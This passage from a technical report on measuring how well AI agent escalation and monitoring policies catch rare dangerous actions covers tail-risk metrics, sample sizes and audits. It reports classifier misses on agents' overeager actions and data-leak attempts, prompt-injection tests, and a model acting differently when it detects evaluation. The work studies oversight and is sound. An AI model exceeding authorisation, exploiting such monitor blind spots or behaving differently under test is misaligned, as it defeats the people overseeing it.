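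The minimisation formula gives the same values. For Policy D's worst 0.1%, setting η to zero gives 0.01 ÷ 0.001 = 10, and any higher value of η gives a larger result. A simpler definition of CVaR, the average of the outcomes at VaR or worse, can be badly wrong on data like these. Policy D's VaR is zero, so this definition would average all 10,000 of its decisions and give 0.01 instead of 10, making Policy D look 100 times safer than Policy C. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) first defines CVaR this way, then uses the minimisation formula for the optimisation.

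### How narrow the tail has to be

If the tail contains every decision that has a loss, CVaR equals the mean loss divided by the tail's share of decisions, so it ranks policies exactly as the mean does. Policy B's five misses are about 0.005% of its 98,000 unreviewed decisions. If only misses carry a loss, CVaR adds no information to the mean unless the tail holds fewer than five decisions. Policy B's CVaR over the worst 5% or 1% of decisions is therefore its mean loss multiplied by 20 or 100.

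The result also depends on which decisions are counted. If CVaR covered only unreviewed decisions and Policy D sent 5,000 of its harmless ones to a reviewer, its worst 0.1% would be five decisions instead of ten, and its CVaR would double from 10 to 20 even though it missed no more critical decisions. Calculating CVaR over all decisions, reviewed or not, avoids this. It also lets evaluators include the loss from a dangerous action that a reviewer wrongly approved.

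### A tail limit as a condition for deployment

The optional limit on severe losses in *READY or Not*, which the clinical audit did not use, adds a second condition to the reliability target. A policy π must satisfy both:

*R*(π) ≥ *Y* and ρ(*L*(π)) ≤ *B*

Here *R* is the share of cases that end correctly, *Y* is the target, *B* is the highest acceptable risk and ρ is the chosen risk measure, such as CVaR or the probability of a specified severe event. The framework selects the cheapest policy that meets both conditions.

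The paper's appendix sets out how to test such a limit. The organisation fixes the loss function, the tail level and the limit *B* before looking at the held-out cases. It calculates CVaR on those cases, then uses the bootstrap, repeating the calculation on many random resamples of them. The policy passes only if a high percentile of the resampled values is below *B*. If several cases come from one patient or customer, the organisation keeps them together when resampling. If the loss depends on how well reviewers would have done, the organisation must either include the uncertainty about that in the calculation or report the result as conditional on an assumed figure.

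Policy D shows why a single CVaR estimate is not enough. A resample of its 10,000 decisions leaves out the catastrophe about 37% of the time and includes it two or more times about 26% of the time. The estimated CVaR over the worst 0.1% is 10, but the resampled values mostly range from 0 to 30, with a 95th percentile of 30. A limit of 20 on the 95th percentile would therefore reject Policy D, even though its estimated CVaR is below 20. For Policy C, almost every resample gives a CVaR of 1.

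The bootstrap can't reveal a kind of loss that is absent from the data. If catastrophes occur once in 10,000 decisions, about 37% of samples of 10,000 contain none. For a policy like D, every resample of such a sample would have a CVaR of zero, and the policy would pass any limit. According to the appendix, evaluators should report how many observations contribute to the tail, and conclude that the evidence is insufficient if there are too few for a precise bound. A 99% CVaR on the clinical audit's 375 held-out cases would be based on about four observations. Evaluators should also report how many of the tail observations have a loss above zero, because ten observations of zero loss give little information about how bad a catastrophe would be.

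Other methods offer stricter guarantees. *Quantile Risk Control* (2022) calculates upper bounds on VaR, CVaR and related measures from held-out losses, and *Prompt Risk Control* (2023) uses such bounds to choose prompts for language models. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026) criticises one earlier approach for overestimating risk, which would lead an escalation policy to request unnecessary reviews. A guaranteed bound on CVaR also needs a maximum possible loss, because a sample can't rule out a loss larger than any it contains. The harm from a destroyed database may have no such maximum, unlike a toxicity score.

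VaR is also unstable in thin tails. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) gives the variance of an estimated VaR as proportional to β(1 − β)/*f*², where β is the level and *f* is the density of losses at the VaR. At a given level, if losses near the VaR are ten times sparser, the standard error is ten times larger.

All these estimates assume that future losses resemble past ones. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of language-model agents in finance, notes that VaR and CVaR usually assume a stable distribution. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) instead adjusts a filter's threshold over time to keep the CVaR of toxic output under a limit, and tests this method as the worst outputs become more common. The test counts the loss as zero whenever the filter blocks every candidate answer.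 For an escalation policy, this would be equivalent to assuming that reviewers never approve a dangerous action.

### Tail metrics in agent research

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 behavioural benchmarks, lists among the field's limitations that few benchmarks weight their scores by severity.

Rabanser and colleagues include severity in their reliability metrics. Their safety score is one minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations. They leave it out of their overall reliability average, arguing that averaging would hide rare catastrophes. But that product is itself a mean loss. If losses are rescaled so that 100 becomes 1, Policy C and Policy D both score 0.9999. With the paper's severity weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and Policy C's misses classed as low severity, Policy C would score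 0.9975 and Policy D 0.9999. The paper also scores the frequency and severity of violations separately, and those scores distinguish the two policies.

In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) use a tail metric to control an agent while it works. Before each action, their system samples several possible results and estimates how harmful each would be, using fixed rules and a language model. It then averages the most harmful results, giving more weight to the worst of them, whereas CVaR would weight them equally. If the average exceeds what remains of the run's risk budget, the system rejects the action and tries another. After repeated failures it stops with a safe default reply, though a similar system could escalate to a person instead.

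The researchers tested the system against attackers who inserted malicious instructions into the user's request. They then replaced parts of the method one at a time. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Weighted tail | Tail without the extra weights | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 43.5% | 50.5% | 69.8% |
| Qwen2-72B | 48.4% | 69.0% | 96.5% |
| GPT-4o | 40.4% | 67.5% | 71.8% |
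| GPT-5.2 | 48.4% | 63.0% | 77.8% |

Pan and colleagues conclude that an average can overlook rare, serious failures. Their results may also reflect how permissive each gate was. The average of all the costs is never higher than the average of the highest ones, so with the same budget, a gate based on the ordinary average is more permissive. A fairer test would adjust each budget until all versions rejected the same share of actions. Permissiveness probably isn't the whole explanation, because performance on ordinary tasks fell for three of the four models, and a more permissive gate should not cause that.

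The table also counts every successful attack equally, so it doesn't show whether the remaining attacks were less harmful. The paper does plot the risk scores of the worst steps, which were lower with the full method. But those scores come from the same scorer that the method uses to block actions, so a harmful action that the scorer underrates would be less likely to be blocked and would also look less harmful in the plot.

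### Severity scales that only rank

Weighted miss rates and CVaR require a number for each loss, but many severity scales only rank losses. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades an agent's run by the worst thing it did, on a scale from L0 (no harm) to L6. L2 is a reversible change that affects only the user, L4 affects someone else, and L5 gives someone new access or privileges. One miss at L2 and one at L6 have the same average level as two misses at L4, but the scale gives no basis for concluding that the two pairs do the same total harm.

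Even the order of the levels can be doubtful. L6 covers any chain of two or more harmful actions that grow more severe, so a reversible change followed by an irreversible one would rank above giving an outsider access to a confidential document, even if both changes affected only the user's own files.

Owiredu-Ashley reports how many runs reached each level instead of an average. In one test, GPT-4o mini handled office tasks in which some documents contained an attacker's instructions. A defence that marks untrusted text cut the attack success rate from 48% to 40%, but the number of runs at L5 or L6 rose from one to three. Owiredu-Ashley concludes that the attacks that got through had become more dangerous, but the evidence is weak. The experiment's design implies 50 runs with the defence and 50 without. Even if the defence had no effect on how often runs reached L5 or L6, at least three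 of the four that did would come from the defended group about 31% of the time.

Exceedance probability, VaR and the miss rate in each band only require outcomes to be ranked, so they remain valid on such a scale. They still depend on accurate labels for the worst cases. Three language models that graded Owiredu-Ashley's runs agreed closely overall (0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect), yet all three graded every true L6 run as L4. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, human reviewers agreed only moderately on the risk of 125 agent actions, with a kappa of 0.52.

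### When one guessed loss decides the result

Nobody can measure the loss from a catastrophe that has not happened, so an evaluator has to guess it. In the example, Policy D has a higher mean loss than Policy C only if the loss from its catastrophe exceeds 100. That threshold falls to 10 for CVaR over the worst 0.1%, and to 1 over the worst 0.01%. A narrow tail therefore makes the ranking less sensitive to the guess. But Policy D's CVaR rises in proportion to the guessed loss, so whether the policy meets a fixed limit still depends on the guess.

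Publishing the break-even value lets readers compare it with their own estimate. SecCodeBench-V2 reports both weighted and unweighted scores, which at least shows how much its weights matter. *First, do NOHARM* chose its weights by searching for values that kept the model ranking stable. A stable ranking is useful in a leaderboard, but it is not evidence that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

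A cap on the total penalty prevents extreme scores by ignoring any penalty above the cap. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) deducts 0.15 for each low-severity violation and 0.30 for each high-severity one, up to a maximum of 1. Two low-severity violations therefore count the same as one high-severity violation. Four high-severity violations reduce the score to zero, and any further ones have no effect.

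### A limit for each severity band

A different approach avoids assigning a number to each loss. The organisation sets a maximum miss rate for each severity band and chooses the policy that meets all the limits with the fewest reviews:

minimise the escalation rate, subject to *m*ₖ ≤ *a*ₖ for every band *k*

where *m*ₖ is the miss rate in band *k* and *a*ₖ is its limit.

The idea resembles a method from medical statistics. *Hierarchical Neyman-Pearson Classification for Prioritizing Severe Disease Categories in COVID-19 Patient Data* (2022) limits how often a classifier places severe patients in a milder category. In *HNPclassifier*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) provide software that applies the method to any number of ordered classes. The software sets aside some cases from each class that needs a limit, sorts them by score, and sets each threshold so that the true error rate has at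 most a chosen probability of exceeding its limit. It then searches for the thresholds that minimise the remaining errors. An escalation policy would minimise reviews instead, and would count an error only when a critical decision reached no reviewer.

Setting a separate limit on the miss rate for each severity level avoids having to decide how many serious misses equal one catastrophe. Suppose the limits are 5% for catastrophic decisions, 10% for severe ones and 20% for serious ones. Policy B fails because it misses one of the five catastrophic decisions. Policy E passes with 2,500 reviews. A Policy F that escalated 6,000 decisions and missed only two serious ones would also pass, but Policy E would be the better choice under the rule because it needs fewer reviews.

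Limits still require data. Yang and colleagues' method needs at least 59 held-out cases in the band to show with 95% confidence that a miss rate is no higher than 5%, and with only 59 the threshold must catch all of them. The five catastrophic decisions in the example are far too few. If the limits apply to end-to-end miss rates, reviewer errors can also make them impossible to meet, even if the policy escalates every decision.

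The limits also imply how many extra reviews an organisation will accept to prevent one serious miss. Policy F needs 3,500 more reviews than Policy E and avoids ten more serious misses, or one for every 350 extra reviews. An organisation that prefers Policy E is accepting that preventing a serious miss is worth fewer than 350 reviews. If it thinks preventing one is worth more than that, it should tighten the 20% limit.

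## How many critical cases a test needs

The minimum of 59 critical cases for a 5% limit comes from a short calculation that works for any miss rate. Suppose a policy misses a share *p* of critical decisions, and a test contains *n* critical cases. Suppose also that the cases are independent, so that a miss on one makes a miss on another neither more nor less likely. The chance that the policy catches all of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the miss rate after a test with no misses:

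*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If the true miss rate were above the bound, a test would show no misses less than 5% of the time. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), on the risks of agents that act in many steps, traces such bounds to Clopper and Pearson in 1934 and Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983.

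For a limit of 1%, the rule gives 300 clean cases and the exact formula gives 299. Collecting that many cases from ordinary work takes far more decisions.

| Miss rate to rule out | Clean critical cases needed | Decisions, if 1 in 1,000 is critical | Decisions, if 1 in 10,000 is critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 29,000 | 290,000 |
| 5% | 59 | 59,000 | 590,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 299,000 | 3 million |
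| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3 million | 30 million |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 30 million | 300 million |

Someone also has to find the critical cases among all these decisions. Labelling 3 million decisions at one minute each would take about 50,000 hours.

### Passing and failing a zero-miss test

Only critical cases count towards *n*. In the invented example, 300 decisions drawn at random would contain no critical decision 74% of the time, so even a policy that never escalates would usually have no misses on such a test.

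The bound also assumes that the evaluators notice every miss. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing drug safety, recommends that when a trial reports no harm, reviewers ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. If a grader recognises only 80% of misses, establishing a limit of 1% takes 373 clean cases instead of 299.

A reported miss rate of 0% is hard to interpret without the number of cases. It could mean no misses in 10 cases, which leaves an upper bound of 26% on the true rate, or two misses in 500, rounded down. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results in AI developers' reports. Where the reports gave counts, the counts measured different things. One was the number of repeated runs of a single task, and another was the number of separate tasks, each of which the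 model had attempted up to 30 times.

A zero-miss test rejects many good policies. A policy with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would pass a 299-case test only 22% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% would pass 74% of the time. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) describes an exam for robot skills that allowed no safety aborts in 100 trials. Two skills each had one abort and failed. In 300 new trials, one skill had almost no aborts and the other aborted about 1% of the time, so the paper says the first verdict was probably unlucky. The same exam would pass a skill with a true abort rate of 1% about 37% of the time.

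A policy can miss one case and still meet the 1% limit if the test has at least 473 cases, or miss two if it has at least 628. Evaluators should choose the number of cases before they start. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control programs trained by trial and error, recommends adding cases only while a pass still looks feasible. This saves effort, but evaluators have to account for the extra chances to pass. Suppose an evaluator plans 299 cases and extends the test to 473 after one miss. A policy with a miss rate of exactly 1% would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

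The same binomial mathematics gives an interval when a policy misses some cases. Policy B's five misses in 100 give a 95% interval of 1.6–11.3%. A rival with ten misses in 100 would have an interval of 4.9–17.6%, so separate tests could not establish which was better. Running both policies on the same cases helps, because the evaluator can ignore the cases on which they agree. If the rival missed the same five cases as Policy B and five more, all five disagreements would favour Policy B. If the two were equally good, that would happen by chance about 3% of the time. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work on networks, replays the same faults at each level of its test to allow this kind of comparison. It also uses the rule of three to set its sample size, which is a few hundred runs per condition to support a claim that a rate is below 1%.

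### Anthropic's test of auto mode

Anthropic's March 2026 evaluation of auto mode used three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 tool calls from its employees' ordinary work. The second was 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorised. Anthropic took these from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The third was 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data outside the company, many of them disguised.

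| Test | Cases | First stage alone | Both stages | 95% interval, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real overeager actions missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% | 9–30% |
| Synthetic data leaks missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% | 4.4–7.3% |
| Ordinary calls blocked | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% | 0.3–0.5% |

Anthropic published percentages without intervals, so the intervals in the last column are calculated from the number of cases. For this calculation, 17% of 52 cases is taken as nine misses. The first stage's 6.6% doesn't match a whole number of misses, since three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. It may be an average over several runs. Using three or four misses gives an interval of roughly 2–18%.

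Anthropic knows its rate of false blocks to within a fraction of a percentage point, but its miss rate on real actions could be 10% or nearly 30%. Even with no misses in the 52 cases, the upper bound on the miss rate would have been 5.6%, which is too high to establish that the rate is low. Anthropic would need about 220 real cases to estimate a rate near 17% to within five percentage points.

Combining the two sets of dangerous actions would not solve this. The pooled miss rate would be about 6%, but only because 95% of the cases would be synthetic. The intervals for the two sets do not overlap, so the real actions were almost certainly harder for the classifier.

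The second stage re-examines only what the first one flags, so it can only increase misses and reduce false blocks. The direction of this trade-off is therefore clear even though the intervals for the two stages overlap. The second stage released about 95% of the flagged ordinary calls, 4% of the flagged synthetic leaks and about 11% of the flagged overeager actions. That 11% is five or six actions out of 48 or 49, and its interval runs from about 5% to 24%.

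In the invented example, the second stage would prevent about 8,100 false blocks and add about ten misses, or about 780 false blocks prevented per added miss. Given the uncertainty in the 11%, that ratio could be from about 350 to 1,900. An organisation that considers a miss 1,000 times as harmful as a false block therefore cannot tell from these data whether the second stage is worthwhile.

The first stage's 6.6% may also be too favourable, because Anthropic tuned that stage on its set of overeager actions. The set leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed.

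### Cases that share a cause

All these intervals assume independent cases, but misses often share a cause. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier detected the danger but treated something the user said as consent. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the code's shared history. If 20 test cases contain that kind of request, the classifier will probably get most of them right or most of them wrong.

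Suppose a test has 300 critical cases, made by running each of 30 prompts ten times. If *m* is the number of runs per prompt and ρ is the correlation between results on the same prompt, the test is worth about

*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent cases.

| Correlation within a prompt | Equivalent independent cases | Approximate bound after no misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% |
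| 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

With a correlation of 1, every repeat gives the same result as the first run, so the test has only 30 informative cases. Repeats still help measure how often an agent fails on one prompt.

When a test contains misses, evaluators can account for shared causes by resampling clusters, which are groups of cases that share a prompt, a run or some other common source. They randomly draw as many clusters as the original test had, with replacement, and calculate the miss rate across all the cases in them. They repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the miss rates as the interval. If Policy B's 100 critical decisions came from 20 runs of five, and its five misses fell in five different runs, the interval would be about 2–9%. If all five fell in one run, it would be 0–15%. Twenty clusters are too few for the method to be accurate, though. One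 bad run in 20 is consistent with a true share of bad runs as high as 25%.

Resampling doesn't work when a test has no misses, because every resample has no misses either. Such a test also gives no information about how correlated misses are within a cluster. A cautious approach counts each cluster as one case, so 300 cases from 30 prompts support an upper bound of about 10% on the miss rate.

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a cluster. AmPermBench's requests came from only four tasks with very different miss rates, so resampling requests does not show how the rate would vary across new tasks. Running many copies of one agent has the same drawback, because the copies share a model and may all miss the same unusual case.

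*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers the extreme case of a model that infers it is being evaluated and then follows one strategy throughout. However many prompts the evaluators use, they can't learn more than that one strategy reveals.

Shared causes also limit what evaluators can conclude from testing each safeguard separately. Suppose an escalation policy and a reviewer each pass 299 critical cases without an error. Evaluators could multiply the two 1% bounds and claim that both fail together at most 0.01% of the time only if the failures were independent. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* describes a 2020 result that doesn't assume independence. If harm requires every safeguard to fail, the bound is about 3 divided by the total number of tests, here 598, which gives 0.5%, the same as for 598 clean tests of the whole system. There is reason not to assume independence,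 since testers in Anthropic's permission study were worse at spotting the dangerous commands that the classifier missed.

### Thresholds with a guaranteed miss rate

So far we have assumed that the policy's threshold was fixed before the test. Evaluators can also use critical cases to choose a threshold, but one that does well on those cases may do worse on new ones. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, showed this with 1,000 simulated data sets. For each, they chose the threshold that kept the observed rate of the more serious error just within 5%. Only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true rate of that error below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several subsets of the data, did no better.

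Their remedy, Neyman–Pearson classification, is the two-class form of the method described earlier for severity bands. For an escalation policy, the more serious error is a miss. The designers set aside *n* critical cases that they did not use to train the score, and sort them from least to most suspicious. They then choose the highest threshold that misses at most *k* of these cases, where *k* is the largest number satisfying

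Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(*n*, *i*) αⁱ(1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ δ

Here α is the limit on the miss rate, and δ is the accepted chance that the true rate is above it. The left side is the chance that a policy with a miss rate of exactly α would miss *k* or fewer cases. With 1,000 critical cases, a limit of 1% and a δ of 5%, the threshold can miss at most four cases, whereas the simple method would allow ten. With the 100 critical cases in the invented example and a limit of 5%, the threshold can miss at most one, so Policy B would have to escalate more decisions.

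The strictest option is to miss none of the held-out cases. The condition then becomes (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, which is the formula behind the rule of three, and a limit of 1% again takes 299 cases. (Tong and colleagues' discussion swaps two of its examples: 45 cases are the minimum for a 5% limit with 90% confidence, and 29 for a 10% limit with 95% confidence.)

In one application, only 60 of the 6,365 observations in a dataset on mass killings by states preceded the start of a killing. With so few cases, forecasters who wanted false alarms on no more than 40% of the other observations could be 90% confident only that their miss rate was no more than about 20%.

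Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a guarantee that needs fewer cases. Their method covers any loss that has a maximum and never rises as the policy becomes more cautious. If the loss is one for a miss and zero for a catch, the designers choose the least cautious threshold for which

(misses + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ α

A limit of 1% then needs only 99 cases with no misses. If the threshold is set at the least suspicious of the 99, a new critical case is missed only if it is less suspicious than all of them. The probability of this is 1 in 100 if the 100 cases are equally likely to come in any order.

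The method needs fewer cases because it guarantees a miss rate of at most 1% only on average, over both the draw of the 99 cases and the next case. Depending on the draw, the threshold's true miss rate can be well below or well above 1%. A team that uses the method once with 99 cases has a 37% chance of a true miss rate above 1% and about a 5% chance of one above 3%. To be 95% confident that its own threshold meets the limit, the team again needs 299 cases.

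The share of polyp area missed varied across random splits of the data in Angelopoulos and colleagues' experiment on finding polyps in images of the gut. The limit was 10%, and the average over 1,000 splits was 9.87%. The standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits exceeded the limit.

The requirement that greater caution never increases the loss also matters, because Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the true loss can be far above the limit without it. Lowering the threshold cannot increase the policy's own misses, since every decision it escalated before still goes to a person. But it can increase the end-to-end miss rate if tired reviewers start to approve dangerous actions. One repair is to assign each threshold the worst loss at any more cautious setting, which works well only if the loss already nearly meets the requirement. *Conformal Policy Control*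 (2026) extends the approach to choosing how an agent acts, where the requirement often fails.

The settings of a policy with two thresholds, such as one for confidence and one for cost, have no single order from less to more cautious. *CARE* (2026), a system that checks medical summaries, uses the conformal formula for invented statements, which depend on one threshold. Omissions depend on two, so for those it uses a procedure that tests settings in a fixed order.

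### When future cases differ from past ones

Both guarantees assume that new critical cases come from the same source as the old ones. Neyman–Pearson classification needs independent draws from one distribution, while conformal risk control needs only that every order of the cases is equally likely. Giving an agent a new tool or a new group of users breaks both assumptions. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) relaxes the second, but no method can give a useful guarantee for a kind of critical decision that is unlike anything in the data.

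Test results go out of date even without a deliberate change. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied an agent that conducts job interviews, using human scores for 2,611 recordings made between March and August 2026. The agent's reliability changed between recorded updates as well as at them. After about five weeks, the uncertainty in a forecast from old scores was as large as the biggest change they observed at any update. They warn that the five-week figure is imprecise because it depends on a few sudden changes.

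If the figure is even roughly right, the earliest results would be stale long before a test had collected enough rare cases. The agent conducted 32,000 to 91,000 interviews a week. If one interview in 10,000 contained a critical decision, collecting 299 such interviews would take 33 to 93 weeks.

### Evidence from before the test

A Bayesian analysis lets evaluators count evidence from outside the test. They start with a prior, a distribution describing their beliefs about the miss rate, and update it with the test results. If every miss rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible at first, 298 clean cases are enough to be 95% sure that the rate is below 1%, one fewer than before. A prior worth 200 additional clean cases would reduce the number to 98.

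Such a prior is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered the obvious sources, such as a good record with similar products. Suppose a developer's last ten escalation policies all met their targets. If the developer began with no view about its own success rate, the next policy has an 11/12 chance of succeeding, or about 92%. Even that figure assumes the new policy resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

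They also calculated that if a program has run for *t* hours without failure and the evaluator had no useful prior, it has only a 50% chance of running for another *t* hours without failure. Likewise, a policy that has passed 299 critical cases has about an even chance of missing at least one of the next 299.

The risk of a miss can also be higher than an expert's confident estimate suggests. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) examines what evaluators can safely infer from such an estimate. Suppose an expert is 95% sure that a policy's miss rate is below 1% and has no opinion about the remaining 5%. In the worst case, the miss rate is 1% if the expert is right and 100% if the expert is wrong, so the chance of missing the next critical decision is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100%, or nearly 6%.

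### The limits of reliability testing

Engineers met these limits decades ago in aircraft and nuclear plants. Even at aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one failure over 30 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long a test would take for a stricter target, a failure probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. The mean time to failure would be about 10 billion hours, so testers would wait an average of about 1.1 million years for a single failure with one copy of the software running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

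Fixing faults found during testing doesn't close the gap. Littlewood and Strigini report that in one command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units of running time between the 40th and 130th failures, while total testing time rose from 6,380 to 74,364. Testing exposes the common faults first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves reliability less. A fix can also introduce a new fault. If developers rewrite a classifier's instructions after a miss, they need a new set of critical cases, because the old results came from testing a different policy.

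Building several versions of a program helps less than engineers once hoped. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too, even if separate teams wrote them. Butler and Finelli add that no feasible experiment can show that versions fail independently at such low failure rates.

An escalation policy takes less time to test than flight software, because critical decisions are rare and evaluators can run saved ones through a classifier very quickly. Butler and Finelli found that expected testing time falls sharply for a system that receives few inputs but can process each one quickly. If flight software needed an input only once a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the 1.1 million years of testing would shrink to 16 days. Evaluators of escalation policies are therefore limited by the supply of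 realistic, correctly labelled critical cases, not by the time needed to run them.

Any fixed number of cases still leaves some miss rates too low to detect. A policy with a miss rate of 0.01% would pass a 299-case test 97% of the time, so a clean result can hardly distinguish it from a policy that never misses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* derives, for any given amount of testing, the rate below which a clean result is not informative. It also notes that a stricter scoring rule produces more events to count. For example, an evaluator who counts near misses as well as misses could learn more from the same number of cases, though about a broader kind of failure.

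Littlewood and Strigini prefer to design the software's surroundings so that nobody has to rely on it being extremely reliable. At the time, guidelines for the UK nuclear industry did not let designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. A demand is an occasion when the safety system has to act, for example to shut down a reactor, so failure on demand corresponds closely to a miss.

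The equivalent for an agent is to reduce the number of critical decisions. In the invented example, a policy with a 1% miss rate would miss one of the 100 critical decisions on average. If removing the agent's permission to delete production data eliminated 90 of them, a policy with a 10% miss rate would also miss one on average. Showing that the miss rate is below 10% takes 29 cases without a miss, instead of the 299 needed for 1%, provided the cases represent the critical decisions that remain.

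## Finding misses among decisions nobody reviewed

The calculations above assume that evaluators have labelled critical cases. In a working system, most labels come from reviewers, who see only what the policy escalates. Policy B's reviewers would see 2,000 decisions and find that 95 were critical. Nobody would look at the other 98,000, so the organisation's records would show no misses. Policy A's records would also show none, even though it missed 80 of the 100 critical decisions.

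*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) describes the same gap in bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases that defendant, so nobody can directly check an algorithm's choice to release someone the judge detained. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) points out that medical researchers have long studied a closely related problem called verification bias, which arises when only some patients, often those with a positive first test, receive the definitive test.

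To find misses, someone has to review a sample of the decisions that the policy let through. Collecting more records without this review doesn't help. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) proves that the average loss in the worst cases can stay uncertain even with unlimited records, because the hidden outcomes could be good or bad.

### Random audits and the elusion test

The simplest audit is to sample at random from all unescalated decisions and have a careful reviewer label each one sampled. If the audit covers 1,000 of Policy B's 98,000 unescalated decisions, each audited decision represents 98, so the estimated number of misses is 98 times the number found.

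An audit this small has only about a 5% chance, 1 − (1 − 1,000/98,000)⁵, of including any of the five misses. If it finds none, then by the rule of three the miss rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or about 294 misses among the 98,000 unreviewed decisions. Reviewers have confirmed 95 catches, so we can conclude only that Policy B catches at least 95 ÷ (95 + 294), or 24%, of critical decisions.

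| Decisions audited | Chance of finding any of the five misses | Misses still plausible after a clean audit | Share of critical decisions caught, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 294 | 24% |
| 5,000 | 23% | 57 | 62% |
| 10,000 | 42% | 27 | 78% |
| 23,400 | 74% | 10 | 90% |

Showing that the policy catches 90% therefore requires auditing about 23,000 decisions and finding no misses, which takes roughly 390 hours at one minute each. The last three rows account for the fact that a large audit leaves fewer decisions in which misses could remain. An organisation that spread its audits over a much longer stream would lose this advantage and need to audit about 28,000 decisions. Policy B would also be unlikely to pass, even though it catches 95%, because an audit of 23,400 decisions has only a 26% chance of finding none of the five misses in the stream.

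Small audits also give erratic estimates. An audit of 1,000 finds no misses 95% of the time, which suggests a perfect policy. If it finds one, the estimate jumps to 98 misses, and the policy appears to catch only 49% of critical decisions. The estimates average the correct five misses, but no single audit of this size can give an estimate close to the policy's true catch rate of 95%.

Lawyers call this procedure an elusion test. In US lawsuits, each side must hand over documents relevant to the other's requests, and keyword searches or software set aside most of the collection unread. Elusion is the share of that discard pile that is relevant, so it corresponds to the residual miss rate. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, in *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al.* (2018), considered a proposal to sample the discard pile with 95% confidence and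 a 2% margin of error. The defendants objected to the cost but offered no evidence of it, and the court found the sample reasonable.

The standard formula gives a sample of about 2,400 for a margin of error of two percentage points. That margin is too wide for rare events, because two per cent of 98,000 is 1,960 decisions, about 20 times the number of critical decisions in the whole example. An audit of 2,400 decisions would have only a 12% chance of finding any of Policy B's misses.

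*There is no one size fits all sample size*, from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, explains that elusion tests became popular partly because estimating recall from random samples is burdensome when relevant documents are rare. But a low elusion rate, such as Policy A's 0.08%, is weak evidence in those same cases.

### Auditing riskier decisions more often

If the policy gives each decision a risk score, auditors can sample more heavily where misses seem likely. They divide the unescalated decisions into strata, groups with similar scores, and give each stratum its own sampling rate. To estimate the total, they weight each miss by one over its chance of being audited:

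estimated misses = Σ 1/πᵢ, summed over the misses that the audit found

Here πᵢ is the chance that the audit includes decision *i*. If the audit finds a miss that had a one-in-ten chance of being included, that miss counts as ten. The estimate is correct on average because each miss in the stream contributes 1/πᵢ with probability πᵢ and nothing otherwise, for an average of one. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting.

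Suppose auditors can again review 1,000 of Policy B's unescalated decisions. They take 800 from the 8,000 nearest the threshold, so each miss they find there counts as 10 misses in the estimate. They take the other 200 from the remaining 90,000, where each miss they find counts as 450. The next table compares this design with a simple random audit. The typical error is the standard deviation of the estimated number of misses.

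| Location of the five misses | Chance of finding any, random | Chance of finding any, stratified | Typical error, random | Typical error, stratified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All near the threshold | 5% | 41% | 22 | 7 |
| Three near, two far | 5% | 27% | 22 | 30 |
| All far from it | 5% | 1% | 22 | 47 |

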